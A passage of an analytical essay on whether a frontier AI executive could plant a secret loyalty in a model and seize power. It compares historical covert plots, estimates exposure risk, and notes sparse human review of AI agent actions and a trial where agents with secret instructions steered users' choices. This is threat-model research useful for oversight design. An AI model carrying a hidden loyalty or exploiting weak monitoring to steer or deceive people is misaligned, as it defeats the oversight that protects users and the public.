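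OpenAI's figure covers separate tasks of a few hours each, and a secret project would need many of them to succeed in a row. If a project had ten such steps and agents had an independent 46% chance of completing each, they would complete the project about once in 2,400 attempts. Allowing three tries at each step would raise the chance to about 18%, but somebody would have to recognise each failure, and a chief executive without technical training might not. The agents' ability is also very uneven. Udinmwen reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running models. They also still needed supervision on longer tasks. Gear Live (2026) reports that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

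This arithmetic will probably be out of date soon. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect AI agents to become able to develop their successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. They also warn that averages can hide exceptions, since AI might lead every task in one line of research while people remain closely involved in most of the company's work. An overall figure of 26% therefore doesn't rule out that one person with many agents could already do a great deal in some part of the company.

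Redactions leave the public unable to judge how many people this research still needs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Protecting trade secrets is a believable reason for the redactions.

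People still make the important decisions at these companies, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. Pistillo and colleagues note that these people include chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees. If a committee decides, a plotter would have to deceive or recruit its members. But if the chief executive decides alone, requiring human approval doesn't protect against a plot by the chief executive.

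People may not understand what they are approving. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which participants whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. They also estimate that people at OpenAI and Anthropic review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform, and staff read about 50 of them. A plotter in such a company would need fewer people to take part knowingly, and fewer others could discover the plot by accident.

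In 2026, a chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal frontier model would probably still have needed at least a few skilled people who knew what they were building, plus others who switched off safeguards without knowing why. Nobody outside the companies can say how many. If AI takes over the research completely, the number of people who know could fall to one, as in Kastner's story. The chief executive would still need the others as long as any safeguard required a person to switch it off. They wouldn't know about the plot, but each of them would remember an odd request from the chief executive.

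## Have past plots been prepared under an ordinary cover?

Plotters have often prepared behind a plan, a product or a programme with an honest purpose. They then had to keep a secret for anywhere from one night to half a century. The six cases here are two coups launched through approved emergency plans, two products with hidden functions, a coup attempt that an informant spoiled, and a nuclear programme whose visible parts led to sanctions and bombing. The cases differ greatly morally. The German officers of 1944 wanted to end a criminal regime, and only their methods are relevant here.

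### Operation Valkyrie, 1944

In the winter of 1941–42 the German army was losing men so fast that staff officers in Berlin drew up a plan, code-named Valkyrie, for mobilising reinforcements quickly. *Coup by Teleprinter* (Jander 2019) describes how this became a plan for overthrowing Hitler. General Friedrich Olbricht, who ran the office responsible and opposed the regime, extended the plan in 1942 to cover unrest at home, such as a revolt by prisoners of war. Another opponent, Henning von Tresckow, added rapid-reaction units, and the army formally issued the new version on 31 July 1943. That September Claus von Stauffenberg began turning it into a plan for a coup, which he had finished by early 1944.

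Valkyrie's official purpose was believable because Germany was holding huge numbers of forced labourers. The German Resistance Memorial Center's *The Attempted Coup of July 20, 1944* lists uprisings among them as one of the dangers the plan was meant to meet. The plotters therefore didn't need to hide the plan itself. They sent it to the commanders of the military districts, whose normal duties included reporting every Friday on the strength and readiness of their units. The plotters learned from these reports exactly which troops they could call on.

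The plotters did have to hide a second set of orders. The first message would announce that Hitler was dead, accuse "an unscrupulous clique of party leaders" of trying to seize power, and put the army in charge. Others would order troops to occupy telephone exchanges and transmitters and to arrest senior party and SS men. In the terms used earlier, the plotters attached covert orders to a dual-use plan.

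Most of the headquarters staff knew no more about the plan than soldiers at the front, and the plotters meant the staff to think they were stopping a putsch by part of the Nazi apparatus (Heinemann 2020, *Das Ende des Staatsstreichs*). Outside headquarters, the plotters relied on liaison officers in the districts and on civilian allies. Nobody has an exact count of the people who knew the plan. The regime arrested between 600 and 800 people afterwards and executed almost 200, but these figures are a poor guide because they come from a police state taking revenge.

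A soldier who received a Valkyrie order had little reason to question it. His army had approved the plan, the order came from the office that normally sent such orders, and the emergency it described was the kind the plan existed for. Nobody asked him to join a conspiracy, and as far as he could tell, refusing would have helped the rebels.

Even Major Otto Ernst Remer, who commanded the guard battalion in Berlin and had a reputation as a fanatical Nazi, followed the plotters' orders on 20 July. Paul von Hase, the city commandant and one of the plotters, had considered Remer safe because he expected him to follow orders as long as he believed the story that came with them. Remer received the alert shortly after 4 p.m., briefed his company commanders at five, and sent his men to seal off the government quarter.

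Remer stopped obeying the plotters when he learned the truth. One of his officers became suspicious and drove to see Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. Goebbels put Remer on the telephone to Hitler, who had survived the bomb, and by about 7 p.m. Remer was working to put the coup down. The radio had been reporting since five that Hitler was alive. Most district commanders received the plotters' orders at about the same time as that news, and waited. At headquarters, officers who realised they were being drawn into a coup overpowered the plotters late in the evening, and around midnight General Friedrich Fromm had four of them shot.

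An alert five days earlier had already damaged the plan. On the morning of 15 July, the plotters sent out the alert before Stauffenberg was due to detonate his bomb at Hitler's headquarters. He didn't detonate it, and they only just managed to pass the alert off as an exercise. They couldn't use that excuse twice. According to Heinemann, this is why they did not dare send the alert early on 20 July, and they lost hours they badly needed. Fromm, at the top of the organisation, had fully understood what was happening on the 15th, but he only reprimanded Olbricht and did not expose the plot.

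The covert phase lasted about ten months, counting from when Stauffenberg started on the coup orders, or much longer, counting from 1938, when officers were already discussing a coup. The authorities arrested several conspirators during that time, which made the rest hurry, but they did not stop the bomb. The coup collapsed mainly because Hitler survived. His survival mattered so much because most of the people carrying out the coup did not support it and would stop once they learned what it was.

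### The Greek colonels and the Prometheus plan, 1967

The Greek officers who seized power on 21 April 1967 also used an approved plan. Prometheus was a NATO contingency plan for quickly rounding up communists and other security suspects if war broke out with a communist country. Starting it required an order with a senior officer's name on it and enough troops to take the key points in Athens. One of the leaders, Brigadier General Stylianos Pattakos, commanded the only tanks near the capital. According to Close's *Military dictatorship 1967–1974*, the plotters won over the army's chief of staff, Grigorios Spandidakis, early on the morning of the coup, and he then gave the order to activate the plan.

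As in Berlin, soldiers could obey because the order came from the head of the army and the plan included arresting suspects and guarding radio stations. Officers who had heard rumours of a coup could also be wrong about who was behind it. The Danish article *Kong Konstantin og det græske oberststyre* concludes that King Constantine had endorsed contingency planning in the army that seemed to include a military takeover, to keep the politician George Papandreou from returning to power. By the end of 1966 the king could have started a coup at any time. The colonels took over this planning when the king and his generals seemed to be hesitating.

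Anyone who noticed odd preparations therefore had a reasonable but wrong explanation for them. Some officers obeyed Colonel George Papadopoulos, the chief organiser, because they thought he was acting for a large, long-established secret society of officers, when he was actually acting for a much smaller group that had grown out of it. Between twelve and seventeen officers ran the coup, and another forty to fifty willingly followed their orders. The colonels had belonged to secret circles for years, but the plan they took over had been ready for only about four months, and they had to deceive the troops for only a few hours.

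The colonels were also luckier with communications than the German plotters, whom Hitler had contradicted within hours. Their tanks moved at about two in the morning, and by sunrise the colonels held the radio stations. At six they broadcast an announcement in the Greek king's name without his authorisation. Faced with a coup that had already happened, the king agreed to appoint a government they controlled. He attempted a counter-coup in December and left the country when it failed. Military rule lasted until 1974.

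In both countries the cover had to last only until the deceived soldiers could no longer phone anyone who could correct them. The colonels reached that point by early morning, but the German plotters never did. In Kastner's story, the employees who hand over access for a supposed spy inquiry are in a similar position to Remer, except that they have months to discover the deception.

### Crypto AG, 1970–2018

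Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold machines that governments used to encrypt their messages. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) reports that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, became joint owners of the company through a secret agreement signed in 1970. They could read messages sent on machines the company had deliberately weakened. More than 100 countries bought the rigged devices, according to Kornbluh (2020). *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* (Miller, 2020), in the *Washington Post*, reports that the buyers included allies as well as adversaries.

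Crypto AG's cover was a real business with factories, engineers and paying customers, and its Swiss address made it look neutral. Most of its employees did not know who owned it, so the sales staff could recommend the machines sincerely. A model with a secret loyalty could also reach its users through a real company whose sales staff do not know about the loyalty.

But a genuine business did not shorten how long the secret had to last. Each weakened machine was evidence from the day it left the factory, unlike an emergency plan, which incriminates nobody until somebody misuses it. The owners had to keep the secret for as long as they wanted to keep reading the messages. American intelligence had already been exploiting the company with Hagelin's consent before 1970, so the business and the secret operation ran side by side for decades, with hardly any period of innocent groundwork beforehand.

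During those decades several people came close to exposing it. The best account is *Affaire Crypto AG* (2020), by the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, the Swiss parliamentary body that oversees the intelligence services. In 1977 the company's head of research and development went to the Swiss Federal Police through army commanders he knew from his military service. He told the police that German and American intelligence organisations owned the company and had it build flaws into machines for export. Both claims were true, but the operation continued for another four decades.

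In 1994 Hans Bühler, a salesman whom Iran had imprisoned on suspicion of spying, made accusations that the press took up. The police investigated again and closed the case without establishing who the owners were. The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known who they were since the autumn of 1993 and had begun to collect technical details and customer lists so that it could decode the messages too. It kept this from the police and its ministers simply by not telling them. The Délégation des Commissions de gestion found no confirmation that politicians had steered the police inquiry.

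The Swiss service discovered the plot but had something to gain from silence, and it later worked with the Americans to keep its access. This doesn't fit the usual assumption in the conspiracy-size argument that anyone who discovers a plot will expose it. Only the service's leaders knew of the arrangement, and not always all of them. When a reorganisation created a new service in 2010, nobody told the incoming director, who learned of the arrangement some years later and declined any responsibility for it. The first defence minister to be informed was the one in office in 2019.

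Documents finally exposed the operation after two sets of accusations had failed to. American intelligence officials wrote a history of it after 2000, with help from German colleagues, and the German service obtained a copy in about 2005. That copy reached journalists, who began publishing extracts in February 2020. The Swiss inquiry judged it authentic but found mistakes in its account of Switzerland. By the time the extracts appeared, exposure could do the operation little harm. Germany had pulled out at the end of 1993, and the company had gone into liquidation in 2018, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*.

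The number of people who knew is not public, but they must have included staff in at least three intelligence services, some of the company's managers, and engineers who understood what was wrong with the machines. A group like that avoided decisive exposure for fifty years, which is a very long time. However, two powerful states ran the operation, and they could protect the people involved and appeal to their patriotism. An executive who had planted a secret loyalty for personal gain would have none of these advantages, but might still benefit if people who discovered the secret preferred to share in it rather than reveal it.

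### The xz backdoor, 2021–2024

XZ Utils is a free file-compression program that many versions of the Linux operating system include. In late 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to its maintainer, a volunteer who was short of time. Other accounts, which in hindsight look like part of the same operation, complained publicly that the project was moving too slowly and needed another maintainer. Jia Tan gradually took on more of the work and gained the right to publish new versions.

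In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a backdoor that would let whoever held a particular secret key run commands remotely on affected computers. A second affected version followed in March. On 29 March the software developer Andres Freund announced that he had found the backdoor. It had stayed secret for about five weeks after its release, following more than two years of preparation.

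Of the six cases, this one comes closest to the pattern described in the reply to the sceptics. For more than two years, anyone could read everything Jia Tan contributed, and a suspicious reader would have found mostly competent work on a dull program. If the plan existed from the start, the deception lay in the contributor's identity and motive. If it came later, some of the early work may have been sincere. The people who accepted the improvements had no way to tell which was true.

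As few as one person could have known about the plot. An operation that small has almost nobody who could confess, and nobody did. It failed because Freund noticed that logging in to a computer took about half a second longer than it should have, and he persisted until he found out why. He wasn't looking for a backdoor, and he later emphasised how many coincidences the discovery had taken. Under Grimes's formula, which covers only leaks from the inside, the plot would have had an excellent chance of staying secret.

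Jia Tan also needed more than the five weeks. The altered versions had mostly reached test editions of Linux, and they would have had to get into the stable editions that businesses use to provide widespread access. Other people decided how long that would take. A plotter with a secretly loyal model would face the same difficulty while waiting for customers or the army to adopt it.

Crypto AG's secret lasted far longer than xz's, partly because Crypto AG's buyers relied on the company to tell them that its machines were sound. Thousands of technically skilled people ran xz on their own computers and could examine the code without asking anyone. A frontier model that outsiders can use only through its maker's servers is closer to the cipher machines in this respect, because users can observe what it does but can't inspect its internals.

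### The Turkish coup attempt, 2016

The Turkish plotters of July 2016 also had a cover. Many of the soldiers they deployed said afterward that their officers had told them they were on an exercise or responding to a terrorist attack. Turkey had suffered a series of bombings that year, including one at Istanbul's main airport less than three weeks earlier, so the story about a terrorist attack was easy to believe.

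The plotters intended to begin at three in the morning on 16 July, when most people would be asleep. About twelve hours earlier, on the afternoon of the 15th, an army pilot went to the national intelligence agency in Ankara and reported that he was to take part in an operation to seize the agency's chief. He knew only part of the plan, and the officials who heard him did not immediately realise that a coup was coming. But they alerted the general staff, which grounded military aircraft and ordered armoured vehicles to stay in their barracks.

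The plotters realised they were running out of time and started about six hours early. Soldiers therefore blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus on a Friday evening, while people were awake and watching television. Shortly after midnight President Erdoğan appeared on a news channel by video call and asked people to go out into the streets. Large crowds did, most of the armed forces stayed loyal, and by morning the attempt had failed. About 250 people died, not counting the plotters.

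Accounts differ on how long the coup took to prepare. The government blamed followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, whom it accused of spending decades placing supporters in the army and the courts. Gülen denied ordering the coup. Prosecutors dated the last planning meetings to early July, which would put the final phase at about ten days. The armed forces counted 8,651 of their members as having taken part, about 1.5% of the total, but this included cadets and conscripts who may have believed the cover story. Nobody has established how many knew they were taking part in a coup, and the mass arrests and trials that followed were not designed to determine this.

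The leak came on the last day, when the plotters had to give orders to people outside the original group. Recruiting a pilot for a raid means telling him something about it. If a plot needs more people to carry it out, the number who know must rise sharply just before the action, however quiet the years of preparation were. The pilot's warning was incomplete and slow to be understood, but it still did serious damage because the plan depended on surprise at a particular hour.

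Of the six cases, this one supports the sceptics most, but only for plots that need people to carry out the final step. Kastner's chief executive has no pilot to brief, and Forethought's drone army would not need one either, if such an army ever became possible.

### Iran's nuclear programme

In a nuclear programme, we can measure how far ordinary groundwork shortens the final step. *Breakout time* is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb with the material and equipment it already has. It does not include building the bomb itself, which would take longer.

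Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that a bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share. Fuel for a power station usually needs between 3% and 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. Most of the work comes early, because so much unwanted material has to be removed. A country that has enriched uranium to 3.67%, the limit set for Iran under the 2015 nuclear agreement, has done roughly two-thirds of the work of reaching 90%. At 20% it has done about nine-tenths, and at 60% more than 95%. A country could therefore do most of the enrichment work for a bomb while making reactor fuel, and would have to hide only the rest.

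Iran's nuclear programme had a real civilian side, which began in the 1950s under the Shah with American help. In the 1970s the country planned as many as twenty power stations. In the mid-1980s, during the war with Iraq, the government that replaced the Shah's secretly revived work related to weapons. It later obtained designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a Pakistani smuggling network. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb. International inspectors concluded that it had run a coordinated weapons effort until 2003, and American intelligence judged in early 2025 that it was not building a bomb.

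The cover did not protect even the legal parts of the program. In 2002 an exile group revealed a large enrichment site at Natanz that Iran had not declared. Inspectors began inspections there, and the United Nations imposed sanctions between 2006 and 2010. The 2015 agreement lengthened the breakout time from an estimated two or three months to about a year. After the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, Iran expanded enrichment again and eventually enriched uranium to 60%, a level with hardly any civilian use. By 2023 American officials estimated the breakout time at about twelve days.

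Iran's groundwork therefore supports the reply to the sceptics. It cut the last step from a year to less than two weeks, mostly through activities that inspectors could see and that Iran defended as lawful. But Iran's enemies could also see how short the last step had become. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and the US Air Force and Navy struck the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. American officials said the strikes set the programme back around two years, while a leaked intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months. UN sanctions returned that September, and another war followed in 2026.

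This outcome hardly depended on whether Iran's leaders had ever decided to build a bomb. Their opponents responded to what Iran would soon be able to do, and any honest civilian purpose it had did not protect it. An AI company that came visibly close to being able to overpower a government might provoke a similar reaction even if nobody had proved a plot. The comparison is limited because Iran had hostile neighbours and a record of hiding sites, and a specialised agency counted its centrifuges. There is no agreed measure of how close a company is to being able to seize power, so a government would find it much harder to say when one had come too close.

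### How the cases compare

The xz backdoor best fits the pattern of long ordinary preparation and a much shorter secret phase, and the Greek coup fits it fairly well. Valkyrie fits less well because the coup orders existed for months before anyone used them, and Crypto AG does not fit at all. The secret phase was short when the plotters could act soon after their first incriminating step, but when a hidden function had to keep working inside a product, the secret phase lasted as long as the product mattered.

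Turkey was the only case in which a participant's advance warning seriously damaged the plan. In the other cases, the trouble came from a bomb that missed its target, a slow login, an exile group and a leaked history. Crypto AG's head of research did talk, but it made little difference. The many unwitting helpers in Berlin and Athens couldn't betray the secret because they didn't know it, but those in Berlin turned on the plotters within hours of learning it.

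These six cases can't show how often such plots succeed, because historians can write only about plots that came to light, and these were also picked because each had an ordinary cover. The counts of people who knew are rough, and some come from governments that were punishing their enemies at the time. Soldiers have a duty to obey that employees don't have, and a software engineer who dislikes an order can resign. Crypto AG and Iran's programme belonged to states, which can keep secrets and survive exposure in ways that a private group can't. No case involves an AI company or an AI system that could do the plotters' work. The two products are the closest parallels to a secret loyalty, but a weakened cipher and a backdoor each do one fixed thing, so they resemble only the simplest secret loyalties.

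| Case | Cover | Groundwork | Who knew the purpose | Covert phase | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valkyrie, 1944 | Approved plan against unrest | About two and a half years, from winter 1941–42 | A few at headquarters, plus liaison officers and civilians; no exact count | About ten months for the coup orders | Hitler survived, and deceived troops changed sides |
| Greece, 1967 | NATO plan for wartime arrests | Years in secret circles; army planning ready by end of 1966 | 12 to 17 organisers, with 40 to 50 willing followers | Perhaps four months; one night for deceiving the troops | Succeeded; military rule until 1974 |
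| Crypto AG | Genuine cipher business | From the 1950s, alongside the secret operation | Unknown; people in at least three intelligence services and the company | About 50 years from the 1970 purchase | Firm liquidated in 2018; press exposed it in 2020 |
| xz backdoor | Useful volunteer work | More than two years | Unknown; possibly one person | About five weeks | An outsider found it by chance |
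| Turkey, 2016 | Exercise or terrorist alert | Disputed; decades by the government's account | Unknown; 8,651 took part, many perhaps deceived | At least ten days by the prosecutors' account | A warning forced an early start, and the coup failed |
| Iran | Civilian nuclear power | Decades | Unknown | Weapons work hidden from the mid-1980s; breakout time about twelve days by 2023 | Inspections, sanctions and attack |

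## How much does open groundwork weaken the argument from conspiracy size?

The historical cases are too few, and too unlike an AI company, to show how much safer a plotter would be if most of the preparation needed no secrecy. A rough calculation can give some idea, although several of its inputs are guesses.

### A thousand people for three years, or ten for three months

Imagine two plots. In the large one, 1,000 people know the real purpose from the beginning and keep quiet for three years. In the small one, the company spends those years openly buying compute, winning contracts and tightening security. Only at the end do ten people have a secret to keep, and they keep it for three months. A simple formula gives the chance L that at least one participant exposes the plot:

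L = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

Here N is the number of participants who know about the plot, t is the number of years they have to stay silent, and p is each one's yearly chance of exposing it. The silence required, in person-years, is N times t, which is 3,000 for the large plot and 2.5 for the small one.

When leaks are rare, the simple formula gives almost the same answers as Grimes's. With his lowest value of p, both put the risk to the large plot at 1.2%. The answers differ more as leaks become common, because his formula caps the average at one leak a year. If ten people each had a 20% yearly chance of talking, we would expect about two leaks a year, but his formula allows for only 0.89. It would therefore put the small plot's risk at 20%, while the simple formula gives 43%.

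| Chance that one person exposes the plot in a year | 1,000 people for 3 years | 10 people for 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000409 (Grimes's lowest estimate) | 1.2% | 0.001% |
| 0.000245 (his highest, from the FBI laboratory) | 52% | 0.06% |
| 0.2 (assumed, for a secret as grave as a coup) | Practically 100% | 43% |

With the lowest estimate, even the large plot would almost certainly stay secret, so the sceptics' argument works only if people are much more likely to leak than that. With the FBI estimate, open groundwork reduces the chance of exposure from even to negligible. If p is 0.2, it reduces certain exposure to a risk that a bold plotter might accept.

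Nobody has measured how often people reveal a coup plot, and a yearly chance of 0.2 per person is about 800 times the FBI figure. The Greek coup of 1967 is compatible with 0.2, since at that rate twelve to seventeen organisers would have had a 28% to 41% chance of keeping quiet for four months. But 0.2 looks too high for the German officers of 1944. If even fifty of them knew about the coup orders for ten months, their chance of avoiding a leak would have been less than one in 10,000. People who choose each other for their convictions probably keep secrets much better than a random group of employees.

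Cutting the number of people from 1,000 to ten divides the person-years by 100, and cutting the time from three years to three months divides them by another 12. At the FBI rate, fewer people alone would lower the risk of exposure to 0.7%, and less time alone would lower it to 6%. At p = 0.2 a plotter would need both changes, since ten people would have about a 1 in 800 chance of keeping the secret for three years.

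Open groundwork lowers the risk of exposure so much because it adds no person-years of secret-keeping. In Grimes's corrected equation, time when nobody knows of a plot adds nothing to this risk, however many employees the company has.

However, comparing the two plots at the same p may understate the small plot's risk, because all ten plotters would know everything, while many members of a real thousand-person plot would know only a part. If each of the thousand leaked at the FBI rate and each of the ten at 20% a year, open groundwork would reduce the risk of a leak only from 52% to 43%. If each of the ten leaked at about 25% a year, open groundwork would not reduce the risk at all.

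### People outside the plot can expose it too

These figures include only leaks by the plotters. Machiavelli pointed out in the chapter *Of Conspiracies* in his *Discourses* that plots come to light "either by disclosures made, or by conjecture". His example of conjecture is a plot against Nero. The day before the planned murder, a conspirator named Scaevinus made his will, freed his slaves, and asked his freedman Milichus to sharpen a rusty dagger and get bandages ready. Nobody had told Milichus about the plot, but he guessed what the preparations were for and reported Scaevinus, and the plot collapsed.

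The sceptics' best reply to the case for open groundwork is that a company may contain many people who, like Milichus, could discover a plot without being part of it. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst, whose disclosures supply Grimes's data, all discovered what they exposed and were not plotters themselves. Dentith points out that Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service, that Whitehurst had been checking and rechecking laboratory work, and that Snowden said he had found out about the surveillance, not conspired in it. If people like these expose most plots, a plot with fewer knowing participants may still have just as many people who could expose it.

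Hagen notes, however, that all three men worked in or for the institutions they exposed, so they were much better placed to find out than a member of the public. He argues that the relevant number is how many employees are in a position to find out, which varies with the secret and has little to do with the institution's size. He also thinks this number is probably too vague to measure.

The distinction changes what p means, because Grimes spread the risk over each institution's whole staff. His figure of 0.000245 is closer to the chance that an average employee of the FBI laboratory would expose a scandal than to the chance that a conspirator would confess. The 0.06% in the comparison is correct arithmetic, but it shouldn't reassure plotters, because it applies p to only ten of them and leaves out everyone else who works at the institution.

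Workplace fraud gives a better idea of who usually exposes a secret. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, analyses 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Confessions exposed only about 1%. Some tips may have come from accomplices, but probably most came from uninvolved people who had noticed something suspicious.

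The median fraud lasted 12 months whether it involved one person, two, or three or more. By rank, the median was 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives, which suggests that people at the top are the hardest to catch. The data cover only frauds that were detected, and half of those cost $104,000 or less, so they are very different from a power grab. ACFE also suggests that people who work together can get around controls more easily, which may cancel out the extra risk that one of them talks. Still, the figures fit the sceptics' reply better than the theory that plots fail mainly because their members talk.

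Suppose that 300 employees could notice traces of the small plot during its three months, such as an odd request for access or a training job that nobody can explain, and that each has a 1% chance per year of recognising them as signs of a plot and reporting them. By the same formula, the risk of exposure is about 53%, even if none of the ten plotters talks. With only 20 such employees, the risk is about 5%.

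Those inputs are illustrations rather than estimates, and the result depends heavily on them. If the 300 employees exposed plots at the FBI laboratory's average rate, the risk would be 1.8%. At the higher rate for the laboratory's 28 hair analysts (about 4.4 in 1,000), it would be 28%.

Counting potential discoverers only partly restores the sceptics' original argument. A plot that had to stay hidden for three years would have potential discoverers too, and 300 of them would almost certainly expose it in that time. Open groundwork still helps the plotter by shortening the period in which there is anything to find, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who might find it. That number falls for other reasons, such as strict need-to-know rules or handing research over to AI agents whose work people hardly read. A company that automates its research without watching the agents closely may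 be moving from about 300 potential discoverers towards about 20.

### What happens when the assumptions change?

The formula assumes that each person decides independently whether to speak up, but research on whistleblowing makes this doubtful. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a 2021 review of that research, reports that people were generally less willing to report wrongdoing in large or hierarchical organisations, and where they expected managers to react badly. Colleagues share these conditions, so they will tend to speak up or stay silent together.

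Suppose the 300 employees are equally likely to work at a company where each would report at a rate of 2% a year or at one where fear keeps everyone silent. The average rate is still 1%, but the risk of exposure within three months falls from 53% to 39%. The plotter is completely safe at the silent company, and doubling the reporting rate at the other doesn't double the risk there, because one report is enough to expose the plot. Large numbers of employees therefore protect less than the formula implies if the same fear can silence all of them. On the other hand, one report may encourage another, and two people who have each seen part of a suspicious pattern may recognize it when they talk to each other.

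A second assumption is that a leak rate from one kind of secret applies to another. In all 14 studies in the review that looked at severity, people were more willing to report wrongdoing when it was more serious. *Examining Whistleblowing Intention*, a study of telecoms employees in Pakistan, found the same. A leak rate taken from a secret about bad forensic science may therefore be too low for a power grab. But the Pakistani employees were less willing to report when they expected retaliation, and 15 studies in the review linked personal harm, such as losing money or a job, to weaker intentions to report. Someone who is about to control the state can threaten much worse than dismissal, which may make people less willing to report a power grab.

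A crime's seriousness probably does more to make people who discover it speak up than to make accomplices do so, because accomplices would have to confess their own part in it. However, these studies mainly measured what people intended to do, and saying in a questionnaire that you would report a crime carries no risk. Discoverers also have to recognise the crime first, and few employees who see an unusual access request will suspect a coup.

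The comparison also gives the small plot only three months. That suits a plotter who can act as soon as the preparations are complete. A secret loyalty might take only weeks to create, but in the OpenBrain story it then has to survive for roughly six to fifteen months before the chief executive is safe. Over fifteen months the same people become much more dangerous to a plotter:

| Who could expose the plot | Assumed yearly chance for each person | Risk over 3 months | Risk over 15 months |
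|---|---|---|---|
| 10 plotters | 20% | 43% | 94% |
| 300 employees | 1% | 53% | 98% |
| 20 employees | 1% | 5% | 22% |

The fraud data provide a rough check on these invented rates. If exposure were equally likely in every month, a median of 23 months to exposure for executives would mean about a 9% chance of exposure within three months and 36% within fifteen. These figures may be too high for fraud, because they leave out executives who were never caught, but they could be too low for a frontier model, which several teams and outside evaluators may test repeatedly.

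The risk also probably changes from month to month. It falls as colleagues forget odd requests and companies delete old logs, and it would rise if tests for hidden loyalties improved.

Finally, the formula assumes that any report ends the plot. If investigating a report and acting on it took two months, only reports from the first month of a three-month plot would come in time, and the risk from 300 employees would fall from 53% to 22%. In a fifteen-month plot, the same delay would hardly matter, and the risk would still be 96%. Disbelief would also protect the plotter. Even with no delay, the three-month risk would be about 22% if managers acted on only one report in three.

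Authorities can also believe a warning and do very little about it. In *Of Conspiracies*, Machiavelli describes how Hanno, the leading citizen of Carthage, planned to poison the entire senate at his daughter's wedding. When the senators found out, they respected his rank too much to do anything except pass a law limiting spending on banquets and weddings. Hanno went on to arm thousands of supporters, but he still failed.

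Dentith discusses a modern version of the problem, which the philosopher Lee Basham calls "toxic truth", meaning evidence of a conspiracy that nobody will pass on because they fear the consequences. A company director who heard that the main model might be secretly loyal to the chief executive would have reason to fear acting on the report. It could mean withdrawing a product that thousands of customers depended on, perhaps on the word of one junior employee. The chief executive would only need to offer an innocent explanation that the director was willing to accept. Hagen notes that a conspiracy can survive even when outsiders know about it, as long as most of the people who matter don't believe it exists or feel powerless to stop it.

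But someone who discovers the plot may have better evidence than a repentant accomplice would. Machiavelli observed that one person's denial is worth as much as another's accusation unless the plotter has put something in writing. A plotter who instructs AI systems will often have left a written record, if the company keeps logs that the plotter can't delete. The altered model is also evidence, and an investigator can test it without trusting whoever raised the alarm.

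### Which of the sceptics' premises survive?

Open groundwork most weakens the premise that an insider would need many people to take part knowingly for a long time. People who build data centres, negotiate contracts and enforce security rules for honest reasons have no plot to keep secret, so neither they nor the years they spend on this work add to the size or length of the conspiracy. But a plotter would probably still need a few skilled people to alter a model, and a secret loyalty would still require a long silence afterwards.

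The premise that any participant might expose the plot still holds, and small chances of exposure still add up. Both points apply to people who discover the plot as well as to those in it, so sceptics can still make the broader claim that someone may notice. The strength of that claim depends on how many people can see the plot's traces, whether they understand them, and whether anyone listens, rather than on how many people are in the plot. A company can change all three factors, so the claim is much stronger at some companies than at others.

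The sceptics also assume that exposure would come while other people could still stop the plot. A short covert phase weakens this assumption, since a two-month investigation is of little use against a plot that needs only three months. The assumption is more plausible for a secret loyalty that has to last more than a year.

What remains of the sceptics' argument can't show that a plot would probably fail. That doesn't mean a plot would probably succeed, because exposure is only one of the things that can stop it. At the FBI rate, open groundwork raises the chance of avoiding a leak from 48% to nearly 100%. If nothing else about the plot changes, this at most about doubles its chance of success, for example from 1% to 2%. At p = 0.2, open groundwork raises the chance of secrecy from practically zero to 57%. Counting the 300 employees who might notice something lowers this to 27%, and the plotter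 would still have to take power.

Plotters who keep a coup secret long enough to begin it still often fail. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a worldwide register, lists 1,161 known coup events between 1945 and early 2026. Of these, 472 succeeded, 408 were attempted but failed, and 281 were conspiracies that were never carried out. So nearly half of the known coups that went ahead failed. That proportion can't predict how often a power grab at an AI company would fail, because the register leaves out plots that nobody discovered and most coups relied on soldiers.

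Machiavelli likewise thought that an ambitious citizen could gather power in a republic without revealing what it was for, and that few such plots failed at the start. But he considered them harder to carry out than plots against a prince, because few citizens command an army. An AI executive would have a similar problem. The model's loyalty would have to work as intended, it would have to reach the institutions that hold power, and rivals, officials and soldiers would have to be unable or unwilling to resist.

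A lower risk of exposure is even weaker evidence of how often anyone would try. Most executives presumably don't want to overthrow their government, and better odds wouldn't change that. Among those who might, some would hold back out of conscience, because they had too much to lose, or because they couldn't be sure whom the model was really loyal to. A 43% chance of exposure would deter many cautious people. It might not deter a reckless one, since Machiavelli was probably right that the lust for power "blinds men to dangers". But a reckless person is also more likely to make a mistake that exposes the plot.

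## Can watchers tell preparation from ordinary business, and which rules would help?

Someone who comes across part of a plot can expose it only if they recognise what they have seen. Most groundwork looks the same whether or not anyone is plotting, so employees, auditors and officials have to judge how much suspicion a given step deserves. They also need rules that work when they can't tell preparation from ordinary business.

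### How much can a business decision reveal?

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. A 1% suspicion means odds of 1 to 99, and each new observation multiplies them:

odds after = odds before × (chance that a plotter would take the step ÷ chance that an honest firm would take it)

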